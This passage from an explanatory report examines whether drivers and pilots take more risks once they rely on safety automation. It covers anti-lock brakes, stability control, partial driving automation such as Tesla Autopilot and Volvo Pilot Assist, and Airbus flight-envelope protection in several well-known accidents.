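That seems right for highway speeds, but they observed traffic in daylight on divided roads, mostly on straight stretches, and did not record following distances, which the Oslo researchers had found to differ. A driver who trusts the brakes too much on a wet bend could run off the road without ever speeding on a highway. A few reckless drivers could also cause many crashes without changing the average speed. Kahane and Dang cite Harless and Hoffer, who found that from 1993 to 1995, drinking drivers with anti-lock brakes were in 64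 percent more fatal crashes than expected, while sober drivers were in 11 percent fewer. From 1996 to 1998, the excess among drinking drivers was gone.

Harless and Hoffer thought that drinking drivers had at first been especially bad at using anti-lock brakes. Many sober drivers did not understand them either. Drivers used to standard brakes had learned to pump the pedal on slippery roads, which makes anti-lock brakes less effective. Some lifted their foot when the pedal began to vibrate. In one early accident, a police officer did this during a high-speed chase. In a national telephone survey, 18 percent of drivers did not know whether their car had anti-lock brakes, and 65 percent of those who had them had received no instruction. Drivers who did not know they had the brakes probably could not deliberately exploit them, although they might still have responded to how the car felt.

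NHTSA and the industry began a public education campaign in 1995, and the later rise in run-off-road crashes was much smaller. This would be expected if drivers had been misusing the brakes. Compensation would be more likely to make the rise larger over time, as drivers discovered what their brakes could do. However, the brakes also prevented fewer collisions with pedestrians and other vehicles than before, when they should have prevented more if drivers had simply learned to brake properly. Some of the apparent change may therefore come from differences in method. The remaining rise was also about the same in older and newer cars.

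Knowing about anti-lock brakes may not be enough to use them well. A study published by the British research laboratory TRL found more accidents among older men and women who drove cars with the brakes, even when they knew about them. One suggested explanation was that younger men are physically better able to brake hard enough. In an American track test on dry pavement, 69 percent of drivers who suddenly met a foam car in their path did not press the pedal hard enough to activate the anti-lock system or lock the wheels.

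Another possibility is that the brakes work as designed and drivers steer off the road. Anti-lock brakes let a car turn during hard braking, when locked front wheels would otherwise keep it from responding to the steering wheel, so a driver who swerves in panic to avoid a pedestrian may hit a tree. This would explain both columns of the table, since the same maneuver could lead to fewer collisions and more cars off the road. Kahane and Dang also found that the increase was especially large in crashes where the side of a car hit a fixed object, which usually means the car was already sliding sideways. They point out that braking on a wet road uses up much of the tires' grip, so even moderate steering may start a slide.

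The experiments give this idea only limited support. NHTSA tested drivers in a simulator and on wet and dry tracks by having another vehicle suddenly enter their path. Some steered too sharply, but few left the road, and anti-lock brakes significantly reduced crashes on the wet track. Kahane and Dang concluded that they still had no convincing explanation for the increase.

The kind of people who bought these cars is unlikely to explain the increase on wet, snowy and icy roads. The increase appeared in four separate groups of cars, including models that once had anti-lock brakes as standard and later dropped them. Riskier buyers or sportier designs are unlikely to have arrived with the brakes in every group. Winston and colleagues also found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy the brakes, which should have improved the crash record of cars that had them.

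### Stability control

Electronic stability control uses much of the same hardware as anti-lock brakes, but a driver may never notice it. Anti-lock brakes work only when she presses the brake pedal, while stability control continually compares the direction she is steering with the car's actual motion. If the car begins to slide, the system can brake individual wheels or reduce engine power before she knows that anything is wrong.

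If people compensate mainly for protection they can feel, stability control should keep more of its benefit than anti-lock brakes did. Its crash figures are much better. A 2007 NHTSA evaluation, which Kahane and Dang summarize, found that it reduced fatal run-off-road crashes by 36 percent in cars and 70 percent in light trucks and vans. Even with the 9 percent rise from anti-lock brakes, cars with both systems would have about 30 percent fewer of these crashes than cars with neither (1.09 × 0.64 ≈ 0.70).

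This is a poor test of whether hidden devices provoke less compensation, though. Stability control directly counters the sideways slides that anti-lock brakes often can't prevent, so it should do better even if drivers respond to both in the same way. A large benefit can also hide a little extra risk-taking. To separate the device's direct effect from drivers' responses, researchers would need to know how people drive with and without stability control, and the crash figures do not include that.

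The evaluation also compared cars with both systems to cars with only anti-lock brakes. If anti-lock brakes had already led drivers to follow more closely, drivers in both groups were doing so.

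## How do drivers change as they get used to driver assistance?

Drivers who let a car steer and control its own speed tend to pay less attention to the road. Some become more distracted as the weeks pass, and others are distracted from the start. They also drive slightly faster. Researchers have not shown that these changes cause more crashes overall, but they also have no clear evidence that this kind of automation prevents crashes. Automatic emergency braking does prevent many crashes.

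### Emergency aids and continuous aids

Emergency aids act only when something is about to go wrong. Automatic emergency braking, for example, applies the brakes when the car is about to hit the vehicle ahead. Continuous aids do part of the driving while they are switched on. Adaptive cruise control keeps to the driver's chosen speed and slows down to stay a set distance behind the vehicle ahead, while lane centering steers the car along the middle of its lane. Partial automation combines adaptive cruise control with lane centering. It cannot handle many ordinary situations, so the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

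Drivers have little to get used to with emergency braking, as with stability control. Emergency braking may not act for months, so they have few chances to learn how well it works. Aids that work continuously meet all four of Hedlund's conditions for compensation. A driver notices them whenever they are on, and they make driving easier. She has a motive to use the attention they free up, because she can eat or answer a message, and little stops her on an open highway. She also has another reason to trust the automation after every uneventful mile.

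Most drivers leave emergency features on all the time but switch on partial automation only occasionally, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit research group. The institute therefore warns against treating partial automation as a safety feature just because carmakers sell it alongside emergency braking (IIHS, 2024).

Drivers can adapt to emergency aids, especially those that give frequent warnings. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) cites an experiment in which drivers with an adaptive collision warning left themselves less time to avoid a collision. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios also interviewed sixty Australian drivers. One said her husband drove at 120 kilometers per hour on rural roads with a limit of 100 because he expected the warning and the automatic brakes to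 protect him. She added that he did not believe in speed limits, so he might have driven that fast without these aids.

### A month with a Volvo

The best evidence on how drivers change comes from field studies in which IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent people cars for a month and filmed them. In one, 29 drivers from the Boston area borrowed a 2017 Volvo with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that required them to keep their hands on the wheel. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) measured the share of highway driving time that the drivers spent on distractions that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

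Volvo updated the software twice during the study, which ran from 2016 to 2019, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update, group B between the two, and group C after both.

| Share of time distracted | Weeks 1–2, no automation | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, no automation | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
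| Group B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

At first, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, perhaps because they were watching to see what it would do. In the second fortnight, their distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled. Some of the rise in group A may have come from getting used to the car or the cameras, since those drivers also became more distracted without automation. That explanation does not work for group B, whose distraction without automation fell slightly.

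These percentages represent very little driving. In the second fortnight, the ten drivers in group B used Pilot Assist for a combined total of about 36 minutes, so they were distracted for about nine of those minutes. The odds that they were distracted rose by a factor of 4.4, but the margin of error runs from 1.2 to about 16. For group A, the margin of error includes no change.

Group C used Pilot Assist for about 26 hours over the month, far more than the other groups, and was distracted for about a third of that time. In the first two weeks, the group's distraction rate with Pilot Assist was twice its rate without automation. The difference was still large in the second two weeks, but no longer statistically significant. The study is therefore stronger evidence that some drivers are heavily distracted while using partial automation than that distraction grows with experience.

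It is hard to say why group C was distracted from the start, because several conditions had changed. The researchers had begun to recruit people who drove more on highways, and the training now emphasized the benefits of the automation. Software updates had also made lane centering available more continuously and the reminders to hold the wheel more insistent. In the journal version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), Reagan and colleagues suggested that frequent highway drivers may adapt sooner because they spend more time where the automation works well. Group C's behavior could also have changed within the first few days, which a two-week average would hide.

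Drivers used their spare attention in different ways. Group B spent less time on phones and vehicle controls, but its share of time spent on activities such as eating and grooming rose from 1 to 24 percent. With Pilot Assist on, Group A drove with both hands off the wheel 0.5 percent of the time in the first fortnight and 6.2 percent in the second. With adaptive cruise control alone, the changes in all three groups were smaller and less consistent, which fits the idea that drivers adapt more when automation does more of the driving.

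Not every study has found that experience makes supervision feel easier. Reagan and colleagues cite work by McDonnell and colleagues, who tested drivers before and after six weeks with a partially automated car. Afterward, drivers' mental workload was higher with the automation on than when they drove themselves, and it had fallen since the first test only on a simple stretch of interstate. Drivers may relax where the road is easy and work harder where they expect the automation to struggle.

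### What the Tesla drivers learned

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive with reminders. In another study by IIHS and MIT, 14 people who had never used partial automation, 12 of them men, drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Its partial automation system, Autopilot, checked their attention only by sensing slight turns of the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, it showed a silent message and a flashing blue light, which the driver could clear by nudging the wheel or using certain other controls.

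*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) counted 3,858 Autopilot warnings over 12,161 miles. The warnings began with a silent reminder, and a driver who did nothing usually had about 15 seconds before the first tone. After more tones, the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot's steering for the rest of the trip. All but 72 of the warnings stopped at the silent reminder, and 16 ended in a lockout.

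Silent reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles between the first week and the fourth, an increase of 26 percent. Warnings that escalated beyond the silent reminder fell from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles, or 64 percent. The drivers had apparently learned how long they could look away or keep their hands off the wheel before each warning came. A silent reminder barely inconvenienced them, whereas a lockout meant driving manually for the rest of the trip. They let the reminder appear more often and usually cleared it before the tone sounded.

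Drivers whose hands were off the wheel when a reminder began took about 2.8 seconds to touch it in both the first week and the fourth. After the reminder ended, those who took their hands off again did so about 1.1 seconds sooner in the fourth week. Between those weeks, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points and the share spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9, measured from ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after it.

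The 26 percent increase probably understates the change. Autopilot often gave a reminder even when a driver was holding the wheel, if the driver wasn't turning it. Drivers had at least one hand on the wheel at the start of 80 percent of warnings in the first week, but only 43 percent in the fourth. If those shares applied to all the silent reminders, reminders given while the driver's hands were off the wheel rose from about 50 to about 190 per 1,000 miles.

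Eye movements changed less. Around the silent reminders, drivers spent 9 percentage points more time looking at places such as their laps but 8 points less looking at the central display, so they must have spent nearly as much time as before looking at the road or mirrors. However, the researchers could not tell where drivers were looking in about a third of these cases, and they did not study the rest of each trip.

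Rasmussen hoped that people would work more safely if they could see the safety boundary. These drivers learned a different boundary from the reminders, the point at which Autopilot would lock them out. A driver who stays short of that point may still be in danger, because a truck may stop ahead two seconds after she looks down. Tesla has since loosened its driver monitoring, so the intervals these drivers learned may no longer apply.

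The reminders may still have helped, because long lapses in attention are generally more dangerous than short ones. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) adds that short lapses may become so frequent that the moments of attention between them have little value. Mueller and colleagues suggested that earlier reminders and faster escalation might leave less time for distraction, but they had not tested this.

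The evidence on lockouts comes mostly from one driver, who had 12 of the 16. The total number of lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, which suggests that lockouts can discourage even a persistent offender. But three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within two seconds. They may not have understood the message. The drivers were also new to both the car and Autopilot, and a month is too short to show whether their habits had settled.

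### Speed and following distance

Adaptive cruise control lets a driver set a speed above the limit and leave it there. *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering* (Monfort, Reagan and colleagues, 2022) studied 40 Boston-area drivers who borrowed a Volvo or a Range Rover for about four weeks. In free-flowing traffic, they were speeding 95 percent of the time with adaptive cruise control and 77 percent of the time without it. Adding lane centering made almost no difference.

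Where the limit was 55 miles per hour, speeding drivers averaged about 8 miles per hour over it, and the automation added only a little more than 1. IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021) estimates that this increase raises the risk of a fatal crash by about 10 percent. The institute calculated that figure from a general formula for speed and crash risk, not from actual crashes, and left out any other effects of the automation.

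The controls may partly explain this, because both cars let drivers change the set speed in steps of 5 miles per hour, so someone who wanted to go slightly over the limit might end up going well over it. One Australian interviewee usually drove 10 kilometers per hour below the limit but set the cruise control at the limit. Her speeding up was also behavioral adaptation, though it was legal and she considered it safe.

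Drivers often keep a longer, safer following distance when they use adaptive cruise control. At their default settings, these systems keep a longer gap than most people do, and Reagan and colleagues cite a large European field trial in which drivers using them kept longer gaps and braked less sharply. However, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite one study that found shorter following distances with adaptive cruise control and another that found no significant change in speed or following distance. Some of their own interviewees followed more closely to keep the system from disengaging, while another stayed farther back to avoid setting off a collision warning.

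A longer gap does not necessarily leave a larger safety margin. Suppose adaptive cruise control adds half a second to the gap, but a distracted driver takes a second longer to brake. She is safer than before when the automation brakes correctly, but has half a second less to spare than before when it fails and she has to brake herself. Whether she is safer overall depends on how often the automation fails and how well she was watching, neither of which can be determined from following distance.

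### Trust, attention and old habits

Trust may be one reason attention declines. At the Japan Automobile Research Institute, 55 people who had never used partial automation supervised it in a simulator for 15 minutes. The car ahead then braked too hard for the automation to handle, and they had to take over. They rated their trust in the automation four times during the session, and afterwards estimated how much their minds had wandered. Those whose trust had increased most reported more mind-wandering.

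The correlation between growth in trust and mind-wandering was weak, at 0.30, with a margin of error running from almost zero to 0.52. Growth in trust accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in mind-wandering. The effect could also run the other way, since people whose minds wandered may have noticed fewer faults and so trusted the automation more. Average trust rose mainly during a short practice drive and hardly changed over the next 15 minutes, so the experiment does not show trust and mind-wandering rising together minute by minute.

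Briefings before the drive had no clear effect on how trust developed. People who had learned how the automation sensed its surroundings took over in a median of 2.1 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for those whose briefing emphasized its limits. Those given only minimal instructions took 2.7 seconds, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups. Simply telling drivers that automation has limits may not prepare them to take over.

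Most participants in these experiments were new to the technology, but the drivers interviewed in Australia had owned their current cars for an average of 2.3 years. One driver realized after stopping at traffic lights that they could not remember how the car had stopped. The adaptive cruise control had followed the car in front to a halt. On another occasion there was no car to follow, and the driver had to brake hard after noticing that the light was red. The driver also admitted switching the system on when too tired to drive safely.

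Some habits carried over to cars without the equipment. One driver used to blind-spot warnings would take no signal to mean the lane was clear, even in a car without the system. Another nearly reversed into a pole after forgetting that their son's car had no parking sensors. So an aid could reduce crashes in cars that have it while making its users more likely to crash in other cars. A comparison of equipped and unequipped cars would count those extra crashes against the unequipped cars, making the aid look better than it was.

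These accounts help explain how people adapt, but they cannot show how common each change is. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios recruited volunteers online and relied on the volunteers' memories. The interviewers also asked about other drivers' mistakes, and some of the most striking examples concern husbands who were not interviewed themselves. The researchers proposed that growing trust leads to overreliance, which then weakens attention and driving skill. That is plausible, but one interview with each driver cannot establish the order of these changes.

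### Systems that let the driver steer

Overriding partial automation may take more effort in one car than in another. Some systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within her lane, while others stop centering the car. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey of 1,260 regular users. Ford's and Nissan's systems allowed this shared steering, and General Motors' and Tesla's did not.

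The participants watched a video in which their car came up behind a pickup truck whose trailer was touching the lane line. Drivers whose systems allowed shared steering were 40 percent less likely than the other owners to say they would pass it hands-free, and 48 percent less likely when the truck was weaving. On a clear road, the two groups gave similar answers about driving hands-free.

Most participants believed that their own system allowed shared steering, whether or not it did, so the difference is unlikely to come from what they consciously knew about the design. Mueller, who led the survey, suggested that drivers become less willing to steer if they have to keep switching the automation back on afterwards. If so, drivers may leave the automation alone because correcting it is a nuisance, even when they doubt what it is doing.

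Differences between the brands may explain part of the result. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, a survey of 604 drivers, warned that the owners of different brands' systems are different kinds of people. Each group included one system that allowed hands-free driving and one that did not, so the comparison was balanced in that respect. But the drivers only watched a video and said what they would do, and nobody has shown that they would do the same on the road.

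### What the crash records show

Emergency braking has a very good record. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) describes an analysis of 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes by a partnership that includes American regulators and carmakers. According to NHTSA, emergency braking was associated with 49 percent fewer rear-end crashes, and the reduction grew from 46 percent for 2015–2017 models to 52 percent for 2021–2023 models. The benefit for people outside cars was much smaller. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* reports that pedestrian emergency braking reduced single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users by 9 percent.

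Reductions this large make full compensation unlikely, although some drivers may still have become less careful. Better technology in newer cars could also hide a gradual change in how people drive.

Partial automation has done less well. IIHS summarizes two analyses of the same BMW and Nissan models, one using insurance claims and the other police reports. In the insurance analysis, the Highway Loss Data Institute found that Nissan Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Neither adaptive cruise control nor partial automation reduced these claims further. In BMWs, the drop in claims was larger with adaptive cruise control (25 percent) than without it (13 percent), but partial automation brought no statistically significant further reduction.

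The police reports initially looked more favorable. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS compared crash rates in 17 states from 2013 to 2022. Rogues with emergency braking and collision warning hit other vehicles from behind 49 percent less often than Rogues with no crash avoidance features. With adaptive cruise control as well, the reduction was 54 percent, and with partial automation it was 62 percent. Rogues with partial automation and lane departure prevention also had 44 percent fewer crashes in which they left their lane.

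Cicchino then checked whether these benefits were largest on highways, where drivers use partial automation most. They were just as large on slower roads, where it is much less useful and drivers seldom use it, so something else about the cars or their owners must have accounted for much of the difference. Better headlights may have been one reason, because the Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have them and the differences in crash rates were greatest in the dark.

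Headlights probably do not explain the whole 44 percent, because other IIHS research found that headlights of the better grade reduced single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15 percent compared with poor ones. People who paid for the more expensive version may also have driven more carefully, or in safer places. Cicchino found no significant benefit for the BMWs, but she could study only crashes in which the car left its lane, because the cars with partial automation also had a more advanced emergency braking system.

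These studies could easily miss a modest benefit or harm, because neither recorded whether the automation was on at the time of a crash. In the Volvo field study, drivers used Pilot Assist for about 23 percent of their highway driving, and highways of this kind carry about a third of American traffic. If those figures were typical, partial automation would be on for about 8 percent of all miles. Assuming crashes were spread evenly over all miles, even a system that cut crashes by half while it was on, or raised them by half, would change the total by only about 4 percent.

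The lack of a clear reduction in crashes from partial automation is weak evidence that drivers compensate for it. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many crashes it would prevent if drivers stayed fully attentive, so nobody can calculate how much of that benefit is offset by changes in their behavior. Emergency braking already prevents many of the same crashes, so partial automation may have had few left to prevent.

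More recent claims data do not settle the question either. The Highway Loss Data Institute studied Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023 and found that combinations of assistance features reduced insurance claims by up to 39 percent, according to CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance* (2026). Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026) reports that the most advanced combination included adaptive cruise control and several emergency aids. That combination's results therefore do not show how much the cruise control contributed.

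The BMWs and Nissans dated from 2013 to 2019, and newer automation may work better or monitor drivers more closely, but some drivers still rely on it too much. In March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious American transport accidents, concluded that drivers' overreliance on Ford's hands-free system had contributed to two fatal crashes, as Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports. The board called for better driver monitoring. We can't tell from two investigations how often such crashes happen, but Ford's system allows shared steering, which is evidently not enough to keep every driver attentive.

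## Do pilots rely on flight-envelope protection, and what happens when it is lost?

Pilots rely on flight-envelope protection, and airlines train them to. This software keeps an airliner from stalling or exceeding certain other limits, whatever the pilot does with the controls. There is much less evidence that pilots take extra risks because of it. In the two best-known accidents in which the protection failed or switched off, investigators found stronger evidence of problems other than risk-taking. One crew did not know the protection was gone, and the other had hardly practiced flying without it.

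### What the computers prevent

In older airliners, cables and hydraulic lines connect the pilot's controls to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. In a fly-by-wire airplane such as the Airbus A320 or A330, a sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which work out how far to move each surface. The computers can therefore limit any input that would take the airplane outside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and forces within which it can fly safely. This protection takes effect just inside the edge of the envelope.

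The most important protection is against stalling. A wing's lift depends on its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. As an airplane slows in level flight, the pilot has to increase this angle to keep the same lift. Past a critical angle, the air no longer flows smoothly over the wing, lift falls, and the airplane stalls.

On the A320, the computers step in before the airplane stalls. Once the angle of attack passes a threshold, the position of the stick sets that angle directly. If the pilot lets go, the angle returns to the threshold. Pulling the stick all the way back raises the angle only to a maximum that is still below the stall. According to *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the National Transportation Safety Board's report on US Airways Flight 1549, this is meant to let a pilot pull fully back and get maximum performance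 from the airplane with little risk of losing control. A pilot who relies on the protection in an emergency is therefore using it correctly rather than being complacent.

Flight-envelope protection cannot make an airplane climb. If the pilot holds the stick back without enough engine thrust, the airplane will not stall, but it will descend. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident bureau (BEA), explains this in its account of Air France Flight 447.

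### How an airplane loses its protection

Airbus calls the rules that turn stick movements into surface movements "control laws". The A330 normally flies in normal law and falls back to alternate or direct law when something fails:

| Control law | What the stick commands | Protection against stalling |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | How sharply the flight path curves up or down, and how fast the airplane rolls | Computers hold the angle of attack below the stall |
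| Alternate 1 | The same as normal law | None, but a warning sounds |
| Alternate 2 | The same for pitch, but the stick moves the roll surfaces directly | None, but a warning sounds |
| Direct | The position of every surface | None, but a warning sounds |

Alternate law keeps some protections, including the limit on how hard the pilot can pull up, so it is difficult for a crew to work out exactly which ones they have lost. The cockpit message indicates that protections are lost but does not list those that remain.

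Faulty speed readings can cause an A330 to lose normal law. The aircraft measures its airspeed with three separate systems, and the main flight-control computers normally use the middle value. If one reading strays too far from the others, the computers discard it and average the remaining two. If those two then differ by too much, the computers cannot determine which is right, so they switch to alternate 2. They also switch if the speed they are using drops by more than 30 knots in one second.

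A loss of electrical power can have a similar effect on the A320. After US Airways 1549 lost thrust in both engines, it stayed in normal law only because the captain had started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that drives a spare generator.

In these cases the computers detect the failure and send the crew a message. A failure the computers miss can be more dangerous. Comparing three sensors will reveal one that disagrees with the other two, but it may not reveal two that have frozen together. The airplane can then remain in normal law even though one of its protections will never activate.

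Frozen sensors can also make the protection act when it should not. In an incident investigated by Germany's accident bureau, the BFU, sensors had apparently frozen and were giving too high a reading for angle of attack, and the crew had to keep a constant input on the stick to fly level. They switched off one of the units that process air data, which put the airplane into alternate law and removed the protection. They could then fly normally again and landed safely about fifty minutes later.

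### Habsheim: the protection worked

Discussions of Airbus accidents often merge three explanations: the crew took a risk because they counted on the protection, they did not know it had been lost, and they lacked practice in flying without it. Only the first is risk compensation. The other two can lead to fatal accidents even when the crew never meant to give up any safety margin.

On June 26, 1988, an Air France A320 carrying 136 people made a slow, low pass over an air show at Habsheim in eastern France. The crew planned to fly past at 100 feet, but the airplane sank to about 30 feet and hit trees beyond the runway. Three passengers died. The A320 had entered airline service only that spring, and the flight was partly meant to show how slowly it could fly.

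The crew still had stall protection, but they had deliberately disabled a separate function that adds full thrust when the angle of attack gets too high, because it would have ended the slow pass. The airplane did not stall, but its engines were idling and needed several seconds to build up thrust. The investigating commission blamed a combination of very low height, very low speed, idling engines and late application of power, according to the cause statement reproduced by the Aviation Safety Network.

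Some evidence suggests that the crew counted on the protection. The commission observed that pilots' training had emphasized the A320's protections, which could have made them feel safer, and had perhaps not emphasized enough that the limit still existed and affected what the airplane could do. But the commission did not establish that the captain flew lower or slower for this reason. It also said that the crew may have descended below 100 feet unintentionally, and may not have taken proper account of what they could see and hear about their height.

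The other two explanations do not fit, because the crew knew which function they had disabled and the stall protection worked throughout. They lacked height and thrust, which the protection could not provide.

### Perpignan: a test of something that had failed

On November 27, 2008, two pilots from XL Airways Germany slowed an A320 down to check that its flight-envelope protection would act. They had taken off from Perpignan, in southern France, to run a series of checks before the airplane was returned to Air New Zealand at the end of its lease. The airplane crashed, killing all seven people on board.

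Maintenance workers had rinsed the airplane without properly covering its angle-of-attack sensors, and water got into two of them. The BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* reports that both stopped moving while the airplane was cruising at about 32,000 feet and stayed stuck for the rest of the flight. This kept the protection from working.

The crew did not know this. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*, a summary of the accident, describes how they kept slowing down when the protection did not act at the speed where they should have expected it. FlightGlobal reports that Airbus required crews to do this test at about 14,000 feet and to keep to a specified speed, 123 knots for this airplane. The crew did it far lower, on the approach to the airport, and let the speed fall below 123 knots. The airplane stalled, and during the attempted recovery its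 nose rose to 57 degrees at 3,800 feet. It hit the sea less than two minutes after the test began.

The crew kept slowing down and waited for the protection to save them, which is strong evidence that they counted on it. It is weaker evidence about how pilots behave on ordinary flights, because the test was meant to trigger the protection. Trust was also only one reason they did the test so low. They could not carry out their full program in airspace shared with other traffic, so they had shortened the flight and were fitting in checks on the way back, under the kind of pressure to get work done that Rasmussen described. AIN's *Accident A320 Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010) reports that investigators mainly blamed this improvisation, which left the pilots too busy to notice the jammed sensors.

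Lack of practice also mattered. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the crew had neither training nor experience in this kind of check flight. As the airplane slowed, the controls switched to direct law, in which the pilot must adjust the horizontal tail with a hand wheel, a task the computers normally handle. The tail was still set to push the nose up, and the crew did not correct it, so the nose rose steeply when they added thrust to recover.

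### Air France 447: a stall the crew never recognized

On June 1, 2009, an Air France A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the controls switched to a form of alternate law with no protection against stalling.

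The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the airplane lost speed as it climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute. Within a minute it had left its flight envelope. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not recognize the stall either. The airplane hit the ocean less than three minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

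The loss of protection did not cause the climb. BEA's simulation showed that if the pilot had left the stick alone, the airplane would have rolled slowly to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude. The speed readings recovered by themselves within about a minute.

Nothing in the report suggests that the crew decided to take a risk because they felt protected. BEA did consider whether the pilot ignored the stall warning because he trusted the airplane. He may have shared the "common belief that the aeroplane could not stall", which would have made the warning seem absurd. That would not be risk compensation, because he would have misunderstood the danger rather than accepted more of it. BEA also considered that he may have thought he was flying too fast, or may never have taken in the warning because another alarm was already sounding.

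The evidence is mixed on whether the crew knew the protection was gone. *A332, en-route, Atlantic Ocean, 2009*, another accident summary, reports that the voice recorder captured the other copilot acknowledging the change to alternate law. BEA thought that the pilot at the controls might still not have understood what this meant. Reading out the message does not show that either pilot expected the airplane to behave differently.

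Lack of practice is the best-supported explanation. Neither copilot had been trained to fly by hand or handle unreliable airspeed at high altitude. They had practiced stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions at about 10,000 feet, much of which covered how the protections work. In the exercise without protection, they knew the stall warning was coming. The margin is far smaller at cruising altitude, where an A330 at its usual cruising speed is only about 1.5 degrees of angle of attack from the stall warning.

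The airplane also gave them fewer clues than an older type would have. In a conventional airplane, a pilot who slows down while holding altitude has to pull back harder and harder, so she can feel a stall coming. In an Airbus in normal law, she does not have to pull harder, and regulators accepted this because the protection was there. When the A330 switched to alternate law, the protection disappeared, but the controls still did not require a harder pull as the airplane slowed. In effect, the designers had offset some of the safety that the protection added by leaving out an older safeguard.

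The warning became misleading late in the stall. The computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the warning. When the pilot pushed the nose down, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by pulling up, and the warning stopped.

### Other crews with the same failure

Lack of practice alone does not seem to explain the crash, because other crews with similar training had come through similar failures safely. BEA studied thirteen earlier flights on which A330s or closely related A340s lost reliable airspeed while cruising, and all thirteen airplanes remained within their flight envelope. The autopilot disconnected on every flight, the stall warning sounded on nine, and twelve of the airplanes stayed in alternate law until they landed.

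BEA found no sign that any of these crews had carried out the steps of the procedure they were supposed to know by heart. Most held a normal cruising attitude or descended, which was good enough until the ice cleared. BEA also compared accounts from seventeen similar events and found that many crews had been surprised by the stall warning and were inclined to disbelieve it. The Air France crew's failure to react to the first brief warnings was therefore fairly typical. Their steep climb was unusual, although two pilots on a Brazilian flight in 2003 had made violent inputs after a similar failure and regained control.

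The thirteen safe outcomes show that losing the protection was usually survivable, even for crews with little preparation. But we cannot use them to estimate how often this failure leads to disaster. The flights qualified for the comparison partly because their crews had survived to report them, and BEA left out several other events for lack of information.

### US Airways 1549: protection with a cost

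On January 15, 2009, an A320 taking off from New York's LaGuardia airport struck a flock of geese and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Three and a half minutes later, the captain landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived, five of them with serious injuries.

The crew had time for only about a third of the emergency checklist, which Airbus had designed for engine failures above 20,000 feet. The captain kept the flight-envelope protection working by starting the auxiliary power unit right away, although that step came later in the list. He believed he was keeping a safe speed, but for the last 200 feet he was flying 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that leaves a normal margin above the stall. The stall protection was active from 150 feet down to the water.

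The NTSB blamed stress and a very high workload for his low speed, and did not suggest that he flew slowly because he trusted the protection. The A320 also has a spoken low-speed warning, but the ground-proximity alarms, which sounded 15 times in the last 300 feet, had priority over it.

In the last 50 feet, the captain pulled the stick all the way back to raise the nose and soften the impact. The airplane did not respond fully and touched down at an angle of attack of 13 to 14 degrees, below the maximum of 17.5 for its weight and flap setting. The investigators' technical study, quoted in the pilot discussion *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, attributes this to the software, which also damps slow up-and-down oscillations of the flight path while the stall protection is active. This damping reduced the captain's nose-up input.

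So about 3.5 degrees of margin went unused, and *Airbus SAS A320-214*, an account by the American aviation regulator, the FAA, states that the protection inhibited the final pull-up. But he had no engine power, was well below his intended speed and could not watch the speed display closely. A pilot pulling fully back in those conditions without protection could easily have stalled, so the unused margin does not show that he would have done better without it. The NTSB mainly criticized the training, which had not taught pilots that the airplane might respond less than they expected.

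### Do pilots lose their manual skills?

In a simulator study published in 2016 by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an instrument approach by hand, without automation. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did.

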